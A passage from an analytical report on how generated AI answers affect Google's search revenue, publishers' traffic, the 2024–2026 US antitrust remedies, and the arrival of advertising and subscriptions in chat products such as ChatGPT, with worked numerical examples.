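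The figures for clicks and prices support him. Rijo gives Google's growth in paid clicks for the third quarter and for the first nine months of 2026, which together imply the growth for the first half:

| Change from a year earlier | Paid clicks | Cost per click | Search revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | +7% | +7% | +15% |
| First half of 2026 | About +12 or 13% | About +4% | About +18% |
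| Third quarter of 2026 | +8% | +4% | +12% |

Exchange rates affect what a click is worth in dollars, but they don't directly affect the number of clicks. Most of the slowdown between the first half of 2026 and the third quarter was in clicks. Rounding could hide a fall of about a percentage point in price growth, which is roughly what exchange rates would explain. The slowdown in clicks must have come mainly from the other causes.

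Even so, paid clicks grew slightly faster than they had a year earlier. The count also includes clicks on ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google's app store, so it is an imperfect measure of ad clicks on results pages.

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the day after the results, wiping out about $482 billion of market value. It was their worst day since the company began trading in 2004. Investors had reasons to sell besides AI Mode, so the fall is a poor measure of how much damage they thought it was doing. The company spent $9.07 billion more cash than it took in, when analysts had expected a shortfall of about $2.7 billion. Earnings were $2.12 a share against about $3.01 expected, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026).

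### More queries that earn less

Google's revenue growth could slow even while its queries grew at their fastest rate in five years, if enough queries moved to a format that earned less. Suppose a search engine has 100 queries that earn an average of $1 each. Queries grow by 20%, to 120, but a fifth of them (24) move to a new format that earns half as much per query. The other 96 earn $96 and the 24 earn $12, so revenue grows by only 8%, to $108.

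| Share of queries earning half as much | Revenue after queries grow 20% |
|---|---|
| None | +20% |
| A fifth | +8% |
| A third | No change |
| Half | −10% |

These numbers are invented, because Google has published neither its rate of query growth nor AI Mode's share of queries or earnings.

The new format cost this engine $12 only if people would have made the same 24 queries in the old format. If they would not have searched at all, it added $12. If half of the 24 replaced ordinary searches and half were extra, the engine broke even. A search engine can therefore earn less per query and still earn more in total, and outsiders can't tell whether Google has gained, lost or broken even.

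Follow-up questions can also lower revenue per query without lowering revenue, if Google counts them as queries. When someone asks AI Mode four questions about golf shoes instead of searching once, then clicks the same ad, revenue per query falls by three-quarters. Google earns the same amount from the ad, and its only added expense is generating the extra answers.

### Whether Google's answers are displacing its ads

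A Google executive has confirmed that AI Mode earns less, which is better evidence than outside estimates. The lower earnings resemble the loss of ad clicks in White's and Taylor's models, but AI Mode might also earn less because people ask it more questions that don't interest advertisers, or because Google has been showing fewer ads there. Neither would be revenue cannibalisation, because the answers would not be taking clicks from ads.

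Google could separate these causes by showing AI Mode to some randomly chosen users and ordinary results to others, then comparing the two groups' ad clicks over several months for the same kinds of purchase. It probably has such data but has not published them.

Higher prices per click could also make up for some lost clicks. Suppose a shopper used to click four ads at $2 each before buying a pair of shoes. If AI Mode narrows the choice first, the shopper may click only one. That click is much more likely to lead to a sale, so a retailer that was willing to pay $8 in total might eventually pay nearly that much for it. How close the price gets to $8 depends on how many retailers are bidding. Google's cost per click rose no faster in the third quarter than earlier in the year, so any such adjustment was too small to show up in the average.

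Forrester argues that AI Mode is the only one of Google's reasons that will keep growing, because Google is promoting it. AI Mode queries probably will keep growing, but the gap in earnings may not last. Google faced a similar problem with Shorts, YouTube's short videos, which it had to learn to sell ads on. By October 2025, according to Alphabet, Shorts earned more per hour watched in the United States than YouTube's traditional video ads did. Search may be harder because a thorough answer can remove the reason to click, a problem that short videos don't pose for video ads.

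Google made more than 100 improvements to AI Mode in one quarter of 2025 and expanded it to 40 languages. A firm sure of keeping its users would have had good reason to keep AI Mode small until it earned as much as ordinary search. The expansion is therefore evidence that Google did not take its users for granted, and it is also hard to describe as inertia.

The expansion is much weaker evidence of what Google would have done without ChatGPT. Gilbert and Newbery's argument about a monopolist under threat fits AI Mode well. If 100 million people are asking a competitor about hotels, Google is better off giving an answer that earns half as much than losing the search altogether. The expansion is therefore evidence that competition changed Google's behaviour, as would also be expected if Google had held back before.

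Google put AI Overviews, which reportedly earned as much as ordinary search, on everyone's results page, but at first offered AI Mode, which earned less, as an option. In September 2025 Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, posted that AI Mode would become the default, then said two days later that he had not meant it was replacing the main search page. Google may have been cautious because it wanted to protect revenue, or because it was unsure whether most people wanted a conversation when they searched.

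Little evidence supports a report that Google was retreating from AI Mode after its bad quarter. One user found the AI Mode button missing from a browser session on 30 October 2026 but still had it in others. Rijo notes that Google expanded ads in AI Mode to ten more countries that same week.

Google's promotion of generated answers also doesn't show that they improve search. Pichai told investors that AI Overviews and AI Mode had raised user satisfaction on all of Google's measures, but Google did not release those measures. The randomised field experiment cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found no gain in satisfaction from AI Overviews. It did not establish whether AI Mode, which people more often choose for themselves, raises satisfaction.

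### More ads in AI Mode

Google said its remedy was to show AI Mode ads "to more users and more queries". It also planned to place ads in later turns of conversations in the United States, according to *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

*Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads* (Rijo, 2026) describes an example that the search consultant Glenn Gabe posted in November 2026. Gabe had asked about a brand of golf shoes. The answer described some features, followed by questions about sizes, widths and spikes. Below it was a block labelled "Sponsored" with four pairs of shoes. The block's heading, which included the phrase "If you're exploring these walking models", matched the tone of the answer. According to the heading, the shoes came from local retailers, but only two of the four entries gave a location. Clicking one of the answer's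 sources opened a page of product details from Google's own database, with more sponsored shops.

These ads are labelled, but their wording makes them look more like the assistant's next suggestion than ads above a list of links do. The search engine also has more control over what the user compares. On an ordinary results page, a shopper can skip the ads and read a review by someone who doesn't sell shoes. In this case, both the ads and the sources led to shops or to Google.

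Another screenshot showed four ads with one answer instead of the usual one or two, though Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode With Four Ads*, was not sure that this was new. Observers had also seen the sponsored shops in March, months before the disappointing results. The screenshots fit Google's announced plan, but they don't prove that Google showed more ads in response to the slowdown.

Experiments by Sahni and Zhang and by Rashid and Yoganarasimhan suggest that a relevant ad can help users, but that too many ads eventually put them off. Google is under pressure to raise revenue in AI Mode, which is a good test of whether it will still limit ads that earn money in the short term but annoy users over time.

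### Fewer visits to websites

Generated answers can reduce visits to other websites as well as ad revenue. The best-known measurement of their effect on other websites is the Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025). Pew used the browsing records of 900 American adults, who made about 69,000 Google searches in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary.

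| | With an AI summary | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session on the results page | 26% | 16% |

Pew found that users clicked on ordinary results about half as often when a summary appeared. Google objected that Pew had used a flawed method and an unrepresentative set of queries, and said it had not seen the large drops in overall traffic that the study suggested.

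Google was right to criticize the comparison, though not the general finding. AI summaries appear much more often for long questions than for short queries. People who type the name of a shop usually want to visit its site, while people who ask how many cups are in a litre may get their answer from the results page whether or not a language model wrote it. If, for example, question-like searches led to clicks only 10% of the time before AI summaries existed, the summaries would have reduced that rate from 10% to 8%, not from 15% to 8%.

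*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* estimates how AI Overviews affected visits to Wikipedia. Google introduced AI Overviews in English before some other languages, so the researchers compared English articles with articles on the same subjects in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, whose readers did not yet have the summaries. Visits to the English articles fell by about 15% relative to the others. The fall was largest for articles on culture and much smaller for science and mathematics, where a short summary may be less likely to replace the full page.

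The comparison between languages is stronger evidence of a causal effect than Pew's, but it assumes that readers' habits otherwise changed in similar ways across languages. If English speakers also took up ChatGPT faster, some of the 15% drop is due to ChatGPT. The study measures all visits to an article, not just those from Google searches that showed a summary, so its 15% and Pew's near-halving are closer than they look.

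Liz Reid, Google's head of search, gave the company's fullest reply in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025). She wrote that total organic clicks to websites were "relatively stable" from one year to the next, and that slightly more of them were what Google counts as good clicks, where the user does not quickly come back. She published no figures for either claim.

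Her first claim could be true even if AI Overviews sharply reduce clicks on the searches that show them. Suppose 1,000 searches once produced 400 clicks to websites. Searches then grow by 10%, and a fifth of them show an AI Overview that cuts clicks by a third. The searches without AI Overviews produce 352 clicks and those with them produce about 59, for a total of about 411. Websites as a group would get slightly more visits, but a site that mainly answered simple questions could lose a third of its visits per search.

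Reid acknowledged that some sites were losing visits while others gained, and said people increasingly wanted forums, videos and first-hand accounts. The total could therefore be stable even as sites that explain tax rules or review vacuum cleaners lose visits. The second claim could also be true without any site gaining a reader. If AI Overviews mostly remove brief visits to check a fact, the remaining visits will be longer on average.

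### What happens to the pages behind the answers

Generated answers depend on facts that someone else has published. Suppose a website spends $300 testing vacuum cleaners and writing a review. The page gets 50,000 visits from search and earns $400, at $8 of advertising revenue per thousand visits. If visits fall by 15%, it earns $340 and still makes a profit. If they fall by nearly half, as a literal reading of Pew's comparison would imply, it earns about $213 and loses money.

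The first pages to disappear would be those that barely covered their costs, which may include detailed pages on subjects few people search for. Large publishers could continue to cover popular topics. Answers about a common vacuum cleaner might stay as good as before, while answers about a rare model might gradually come to depend on the manufacturer's own description.

Every company that generates answers benefits from these pages, but none bears the whole loss if they disappear. If a review site closes, Google, OpenAI and Perplexity all lose a source. Google has more to lose than the others because it handles most searches and also sells ads on other companies' sites. That may give it some reason to protect publishers, although it earns far more from its own pages than from theirs.

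Google showed 14% fewer ads on partner sites in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and charged 14% more for each, according to Rijo. Fewer visits from search could explain the drop, but so could publishers switching to other ad sellers. The figure also combines websites with mobile apps, so it doesn't measure how many visits websites lost.

Evidence that people publish less when an AI can answer questions comes mainly from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) found that activity there fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, where fewer people had access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where it was less useful. The quality of the remaining posts, judged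 by users' votes, did not change significantly.

Stack Overflow's contributors are not paid for clicks, so it lost answers through a different mechanism from the one in the vacuum-cleaner example. People stopped asking questions in public, so others never wrote the answers. The same could happen at Wikipedia, which has no ads but recruits its editors and donors from its readers. Nobody has yet shown that AI Overviews have caused a comparable fall in the number of commercial articles. Such a fall would be hard to detect because publishers can also use language models to produce many pages at low cost.

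### Licences, lawsuits and the right to refuse

Licensing deals give some publishers another source of income. Google agreed to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts, according to Reuters' *Reddit in AI content licensing deal with Google* (2024). The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI, WSJ Owner News Corp Strike Content Deal* (2024) valued News Corp's agreement with OpenAI at more than $250 million over five years.

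Such deals favour companies with large archives or material that is hard to replace. Even the best page on repairing one model of camera isn't valuable enough to justify negotiating a deal with the hobbyist who wrote it. A fixed yearly fee also gives a publisher little reason to write one more useful article, because the fee stays the same. Paying publishers each time an answer relied on one of their pages would preserve more of the old incentive. But someone would have to decide how much each source contributed, and publishers would have a reason to manipulate that measure, as they now manipulate rankings.

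Some publishers without an acceptable deal have sued. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, mainly over the use of its articles to train language models. The cases against Google concern search more directly. Chegg, a homework-help company, sued in February 2025, and Penske Media, the owner of Rolling Stone, sued that September. Both argued that Google was using its dominance in search to take their material for AI Overviews, which then kept readers away from their sites. In response to Penske, Google said that AI Overviews made search more useful and gave people new opportunities to discover content.

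The dispute is about whether publishers can realistically refuse to let Google use their pages in its generated answers. Any site can block Google's crawler, but then it disappears from the ordinary links too. In 2023 Google introduced a separate control, Google-Extended, which let sites keep their pages out of Gemini's training data but not out of AI Overviews. Publishers could also forbid Google to show extracts from a page, but this removed the short description under the ordinary link, which helps people decide whether to click.

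Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025 and offered websites a way to charge the crawlers for access. This gave publishers some power over companies such as OpenAI, but less over Google, which used the same crawler for its search links and its AI Overviews. A publisher that blocked the crawler to stay out of AI Overviews would also lose its search links.

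The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025 into whether Google was using publishers' material for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse. In January 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews while remaining in its search results.

A right to opt out of Google's generated answers would help some publishers much more than others. If one recipe site opts out, Google can write the same answer from many others, so the site loses its citation without getting its readers back. A newspaper with an exclusive investigation is in a better position, at least until other sites repeat the story. For most publishers, opting out would work only if many did it together or if a regulator set terms for them all.

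## The antitrust case and its treatment of AI rivals, 2024 to 2026

The US government and most of the states also asked a court to give publishers more control over how Google uses their pages. Judge Amit Mehta refused in September 2025 because the request had nothing to do with the exclusive contracts he had ruled illegal a year earlier, which made Google the default search engine on phones and in browsers.

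### What the court held in August 2024

US law lets a company keep a monopoly it earned with a better product, but doesn't let it protect that monopoly by shutting rivals out. Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained two monopolies, in general search services and in general search text ads, which look like ordinary links. He found that the contracts kept rivals away from the best places to reach users and left them short of data. He also found that the contracts reduced the incentive to invest in search and let Google raise text ad prices without worrying about competitors.

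The finding about investment mostly concerns companies other than Google. Nadella testified that venture investors saw internet search as Silicon Valley's "biggest no fly zone". If the contracts contributed to that, users may have missed out on search engines that were never built, and no test of Google's results could detect that loss.

Google won several parts of the case. Mehta found that it had no monopoly in the wider market for search ads, where companies such as Amazon also compete. He also rejected a claim that Google had illegally favoured itself in a tool for buying ads on several search engines. In 2023 he had dismissed a claim that Google broke the law by making specialised services such as Yelp less visible in its results, so the trial did not settle whether those results were biased.

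### What Google has to do

Mehta (2025) decided which remedies to impose in *United States v. Google LLC*. The *Final Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) turned them into orders that last six years.

| What the government and states wanted | What Mehta ordered |
|---|---|
| Google sells Chrome | Refused |
| Google stops paying for defaults | Google may pay, but contracts last a year at most |
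| Users see a screen offering a choice of search engines | Refused |
| Rivals get regular copies of data about Google's index | One copy of a smaller set of data |
| Rivals get data on what users search for and click | At least two releases, without the data used to train Gemini |
| Rivals can buy Google's results at cost for ten years | Five years at commercial rates, with a limit on use |
| Rivals get data on how Google selects and prices ads | Refused, but Google must report changes to its auction |

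Under the new contract rules, Google can't make payment for one placement depend on getting another. Apple could take Google's money for Safari on iPhones, choose Bing for Macs and promote ChatGPT on both. Google wanted longer contracts that its partners could leave each year. Mehta insisted on a fixed end date because partners had usually renewed without seriously considering anyone else, and because a fixed date would let rivals know when to bid. The rules also cover Gemini, so Google can't refuse Google Maps to a phone company that won't install Gemini.

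The index data gives a rival the address of every page in Google's web index, the dates when Google first saw and last copied it, and a spam score, but the rival has to copy the pages itself. Witnesses said that a newcomer can fairly quickly build an index that answers 80% of queries. The other 20% depend on obscure pages, which the data would help it find.

The user data comes from Glue, a huge log of queries and what people did with the results, and from the search records used to train RankEmbed, an AI ranking system that is good at rare queries. Google keeps the ranking systems themselves.

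More click data would have helped Bing little in simulations by Allcott and colleagues, but smaller companies could gain more. Privacy protection may reduce that gain, because rare queries are more likely than common ones to identify the people who typed them, and a filter that removed rare queries would remove many of the queries that rivals lack.

Rivals can use Google's search results while they build their own indexes. A company with 100 million American queries a year could buy results for up to 40 million of them in the first year and for a smaller share after that. Brave, which sells results from its own index, persuaded Mehta not to make Google sell at cost. It argued that no independent supplier could match that price and that new search engines would have little reason to build anything of their own.

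Google must also report changes in its text ad auction to a committee of five experts, and either publish each change or explain why it need not do so. This requirement would probably have exposed pricing changes such as squashing, but not the earlier experiments. The definition of text ads includes those in AI Overviews.

### Whether chat products can get the data

Chat companies can apply for all of this. A "qualified competitor" must meet data security standards, show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search text ads, and pose no risk to national security. It must renew this status every year. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia said OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo would have no trouble qualifying. Qualified competitors may use the data in chat products as well as search engines.

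However, the judgment leaves out some of what chat products need most. Google's FastSearch service quickly finds a few pages for a language model to use in its answer. Mehta did not require Google to sell FastSearch results to rivals, partly because those results would do little for an ordinary search engine. Other companies can get the results only through Google's cloud business.

Google has to supply rivals with its ordinary results only for queries from human users in the United States. A chat model often turns one question into several searches, and the judgment does not specify whether each of those counts as a query from a human user. Rivals can't use the results to train language models, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*.

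Even this would be an improvement for OpenAI, which had asked Google for search data and got nothing. But the sharing has been slow to start. In May 2026 Mehta declined to suspend it during Google's appeal because it was "still months away" (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). Google may ask again once a competitor is ready to receive the data (Perlman, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*, 2026).

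Later that month the parties were still arguing over whether Google's lawyers could read applicants' business plans. The *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia allowed them to do so only where Google believed in good faith that it needed a plan to assess an application. ChatGPT had therefore become a serious competitor without help from the data remedies.

### Why Google kept Chrome and its right to pay

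Chrome uses Google as its default search engine and supplies many of Google's searches. Mehta nevertheless refused to order Google to sell Chrome, because Google had not used it to impose the illegal contracts. A forced sale requires strong evidence that illegal conduct caused the monopoly to last, and he found that Google's better product and steady innovation had also played an important part. Chrome also relies on Google's engineers and computer systems, so he expected the browser to get worse under a new owner.

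The payment ban was a closer decision. Mehta accepted that a ban might open the market and even lead Apple to build its own search engine. But he thought most phone and browser companies would keep Google anyway, because their customers wanted it. Google would then get the same placements without paying and save tens of billions of dollars. Companies that did switch would probably earn less, which could mean fewer independent browsers and more expensive phones.

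This reasoning is convincing for the first year or two, but less so for the longer term. If Google stopped paying Apple, Apple would lose a strong reason not to compete with Google. Mehta acknowledged that continued payments would leave in place forces that had kept the market from changing.

The rise of generative AI was one reason Mehta decided against a payment ban. No witness at the first trial had called it a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 remedies hearing treated it as a main topic. By then investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. Mehta wrote that this investment gave him "hope" that Google would not outbid a better product, and said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

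### Whether competition from AI is enough

ChatGPT's popularity is the best evidence for Mehta's caution. Google estimated in March 2025 that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and Gemini 140 million, even though Google owned Android and Chrome. People had sought out ChatGPT, which they had rarely done with Bing or Neeva. Google then promoted AI Mode, although AI Mode earned less than ordinary search. If a rival can attract that much use without being the default and force Google to respond, breaking up Google may add risk for little benefit.

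But Mehta also found that people rarely used chat products for the commercial queries that pay for search. This puts chat companies at a disadvantage when they bid for default placements. Suppose a placement brings 1,000 queries, which would earn Google $48 and a chat company $10. If Google offers $15 for the placement, the chat company can't match it without losing money. Microsoft had the same problem when it tried to win Apple's business. Chat companies have investors who will cover losses for a while, but Google can keep paying for placements from its profits.

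Defaults may also matter more as chat products become more alike. ChatGPT was very different from anything that came with a phone in 2022, so people had a good reason to install it. Someone who already has Gemini on the home screen may see less reason to install a product that gives similar answers. Gemini's rapid growth fits this, though Google's models had also improved greatly.

Chat companies' behaviour suggests that they value these positions. Turley testified that OpenAI would be interested in buying Chrome if Google had to sell it. Perplexity offered $34.5 billion for the browser in August 2025, about twice Perplexity's own valuation. Its chief business officer, Dmitry Shevelenko, testified that Motorola had wanted to make Perplexity the default assistant on its phones but could not get out of its obligations to Google. Motorola instead agreed to install the app, but not on the home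 screen and with no spoken phrase to start it.

Google had agreements with Samsung, Motorola and Lenovo to promote or distribute Gemini. Mehta extended the contract limits to chat products so that Google could not repeat with Gemini what it had done with search. He let Google build Gemini into Chrome because Microsoft, Meta and others were also putting AI into their products. But those companies lack Google's share of search, so the practice could have a larger effect when Google does it.

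Later deals helped both Google and a rival. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement for Gemini models to power a new version of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. The agreement puts Google's technology on iPhones under Apple's name, and because it is a deal to supply a model, it may fall outside the one-year limit on default contracts. The next month Samsung said owners of its new Galaxy phones could call up Perplexity by voice, which suggests phone companies had gained some freedom to offer more than one assistant.

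### The appeals

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to suspend the sharing of data and search results. It did not ask to suspend the one-year limit on contracts, according to The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026). In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026), Google argued that sharing would endanger users' privacy and that people choose Google because they want to.

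In its main brief, filed in May, Google largely accepts Mehta's account of the facts but argues that he misapplied the law, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. Google says it won its contracts fairly and that Mehta never found that Apple or Mozilla would otherwise have chosen a rival. His own prediction that most partners would keep Google without being paid partly supports this argument. But partners may prefer Google partly because years of exclusive contracts kept other search engines from improving.

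The government and states appealed too. They want the appeals court to uphold the ruling against Google but overturn the decision to let it keep paying for default placement, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue that Google can otherwise use money from its illegal conduct to "buy tomorrow's defaults", Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports. A ProMarket article challenges Mehta's faith in AI start-ups on similar grounds, noting that monopoly profits helped Google build the cloud computing systems it now uses to compete with them.

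The Justice Department and Google asked for an appeal hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. At the start of December, the appeals court could still uphold the remedies, strengthen them or throw out the whole case.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union has required Google to offer Android users a choice of search engines since 2020. Google's market share there has barely changed, which was one of Mehta's reasons for refusing the same remedy. Asking people to choose also made little difference in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues.

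The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires Google to share anonymised ranking, query and click data with other search engines on fair terms. Google has considerable freedom in how it complies, and Tech Policy Press' *Search remedies in Google antitrust case can work* argues that Google has used this freedom to weaken the measures. In the United States, the government, the states and the technical committee have more control over the details.

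The Act was written with search engines in mind, so it was unclear whether chatbot providers could claim the data. The European Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to decide this and to specify what Google must share.

In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to set rules for the company. The status covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini app, though the regulator said it would keep the app's exclusion under review. Its January 2026 proposals included choice screens on Android phones and in Chrome, as well as the opt-out for publishers, but would not require Google to share click data with rivals.

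## Advertising and subscriptions in chat products, 2024 to 2026

A chat company that wants to outbid Google for placement on phones first needs a way to make money from the questions people ask. It can charge users a flat fee, charge advertisers per view or click, or take a commission on purchases, and each method rewards a different kind of answer.

### What each way of charging rewards

Suppose a chat product shows one ad with every reply, and 1,000 people ask it which vacuum cleaner to buy. After a vague answer, they each send three messages before they decide or give up, 40 click an ad, and 10 buy through the product. After a complete answer, they each send two messages, 25 click an ad, and 20 buy through the product.

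| How the company charges | Revenue from vague answers | Revenue from complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| $25 per thousand ad views | $75 | $50 |
| $2 per click | $80 | $50 |
| 5% commission on a $200 sale | $100 | $200 |

These invented figures are based on the assumption that better answers displace ads, as in Taylor's model. If a better answer came with a better-chosen ad, as *Monetizing Intelligence* assumes, clicks could rise instead.

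Charging advertisers per view rewards long conversations, because a product that answers the question in one reply shows fewer ads. It also gives the company little immediate reason to care whether the ads are useful. Charging per click gives it that reason, because an ad nobody clicks earns nothing, but the company also loses revenue when an answer is so good that the user doesn't need the ad.

Commission comes closest to rewarding a good recommendation, especially if the company loses its fee when the buyer returns the goods. But the company earns nothing when its chatbot tells someone to repair an old vacuum cleaner or to buy from a shop that pays no fee. It also has a reason to favor a brand that pays 10% over one that pays 5%. OpenAI began taking commission in September 2025, when it let Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. It said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT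 recommended.

A subscriber has already paid, so no single answer changes this month's revenue. The company has to give answers good enough to make people renew, and it gains no revenue by leaving a question half answered. But each answer costs it money. If an ordinary reply costs 1 cent and a long research task costs $1, someone who pays $20 a month and asks 300 ordinary questions leaves the company $17. Someone who also orders 40 research tasks costs it $43, a loss of $23. The company therefore makes the most from subscribers who hardly use the product, and may lose money on those who get the most out of it.

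The company can respond by limiting use, switching people to a cheaper model or charging more. As limits tighten, a flat subscription starts to resemble a charge for each answer. OpenAI corrected a billing error in November 2026 and then warned subscribers that their allowances for GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model, would run down 40% faster, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026).

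Ads don't solve the problem of heavy users either, because those who buy little are still expensive to serve. At a cent per question, a student who asks 500 chemistry questions costs the provider $5 and may never see an ad that anyone would pay much for.

### Ads arrive in ChatGPT

Perplexity tried ads before OpenAI did. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) cites a 2024 report of its tests. Advertisers paid to suggest a labeled follow-up question beside the answer, and Perplexity's own system wrote the reply. The company stopped taking new advertisers in October 2025 and was abandoning ads by February 2026. Its executives said users had to be able to believe they were getting the best answer. Perplexity had a small audience and earned very little from the trial, so it gave up almost no revenue by ending it. The episode shows that executives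 worried about trust, but it is not evidence that the ads drove users away.

*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million paying consumers early in 2026. Only about one in 18 users therefore paid, and OpenAI had to cover the cost of serving the rest. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had called advertising a last resort in 2024. On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States on the free tier and on Go, which cost $8 a month. The $20 Plus and $200 Pro subscriptions and the business versions would stay free of ads.

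Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*, reports that OpenAI's announcement included promises to label ads clearly, never to sell conversations to advertisers and to let users turn off personalisation. OpenAI also promised answer independence, meaning that ads would not influence what ChatGPT says. It said it would not try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT, a promise aimed at the main fault of charging advertisers by the view, which is the incentive to prolong use.

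The business then changed quickly. OpenAI uses an annualised rate, which scales revenue from a short period up to a full year.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Annualised ad revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | US test began at $60 per thousand views, with a minimum spend of at least $200,000 | |
| 26 March | More than 600 advertisers | $0.1 billion |
| 17 April | Reported prices as low as $25 per thousand views | |
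| 5 May | Any US business could buy ads, with no minimum and the option to pay by the click | |
| 31 August | Tens of thousands of advertisers, over 40 countries | $1 billion |
| November, before the holiday sales | | $2 billion |
| After Cyber Monday, 30 November | | $3 billion |

The entries up to May come from PPC Land. The August figures are from OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and the last two rates are from EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). According to *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (Rijo, 2026), 63 countries were on the list by 24 September.

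The move to click pricing shifted risk from advertisers to OpenAI. At $60 per thousand views, an advertiser paid $6 a click if 1% of viewers clicked and $12 if 0.5% did. An advertiser that pays by the click knows the price in advance, and OpenAI earns nothing if nobody clicks. By August most campaigns were priced by the click or had bids set to get a result such as a sale. The Information reported that OpenAI was also courting car washes and dry cleaners, with ads meant to prompt a booking or a purchase. OpenAI took three months to make the same change that web advertising made between the banners of the 1990s and GoTo's auction.

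It is less clear whether the ads work. OpenAI cited an online shop that made back three times what it spent, but OpenAI chose the example. A few days earlier, advertising agencies had complained on LinkedIn that they saw no results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Ads Hit $1 Billion Faster Than Google Ever Did* raises the possibility that much of the early money came from companies trying something new.

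Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the annualised figure of $3 billion was extrapolated from a single peak day of sales, according to InternetUA. OpenAI had projected $2.5 billion of ad revenue for 2026. If the annualised rate rose steadily between the published figures, then stayed at $3 billion through December, the year's total would be only about $0.9 billion. OpenAI looks likely to miss its projection by a wide margin, unless the projection counts orders for later delivery.

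Ads were still a small part of OpenAI's business. The company's total revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). It expected to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026.

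A company that adds a cheaper tier with ads can also lose subscribers. In four experiments with 1,063 people, Rosendo-Rios and Shukla found that adding one ad-supported plan between a limited free plan and a full subscription attracted free users but also tempted subscribers to downgrade. With two ad-supported plans, one free and one with fewer ads and a low fee, free users still moved up and subscribers mostly stayed. OpenAI's Free and Go tiers somewhat resemble this arrangement. The experiments measured intentions, though, which are a poor guide to whether someone will cancel a $20 subscription.

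### What the other companies decided

Google told reporters in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, which left it free to introduce them later. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that month that he was surprised OpenAI had moved so early, and questioned how ads fit with an assistant people need to trust. Google could hold off on ads in Gemini because it was already selling them in AI Mode, which answers many of the same questions, and its search profits could fund Gemini while the app tried to win users from ChatGPT.

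Microsoft has shown ads in Copilot since 2023, when it was called Bing Chat. Microsoft said at the time that it wanted to share the revenue with publishers whose pages had contributed to the answers. In Copilot, ads appear below the reply, with a sentence connecting them to the conversation. Microsoft already had advertisers and an auction from Bing, so putting ads in chat cost it little, and it had few profits from ordinary search to protect.

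Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would stay ad-free. It argued that people tell an assistant about private and difficult things, and that an ad-funded assistant has to consider whether a conversation offers a chance to sell something. For example, someone who can't sleep might need to talk about stress, but an advertiser would rather sell them a mattress. Anthropic also argued that even ads shown separately from the answers would give the company an incentive to keep people talking. It said it would explain its reasons if it changed the policy.

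This argument is sound as far as it goes, but Anthropic gives up less by refusing ads than OpenAI would. It earns most of its money from businesses, and relatively few consumers use Claude. Being ad-free also helps it sell subscriptions, and it advertised the policy during the Super Bowl. Altman replied that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI wants to reach billions who can't pay. He also had an obvious interest in saying so, but his point is fair. Charging for subscriptions instead of running ads keeps advertisers from influencing the answers, but it also excludes many potential users.

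### When showing an ad is worth it

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company that decides, for every question from a free user, whether to show an ad. An ad brings in revenue now, but an answer without one makes the user more likely to stay and perhaps to subscribe later. The company should show the ad only if that revenue is at least as much as the future value it gives up.

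In simplified form, the gain from showing an ad is

Gain = P × R + d × (F<sub>ad</sub> − F<sub>free</sub>)

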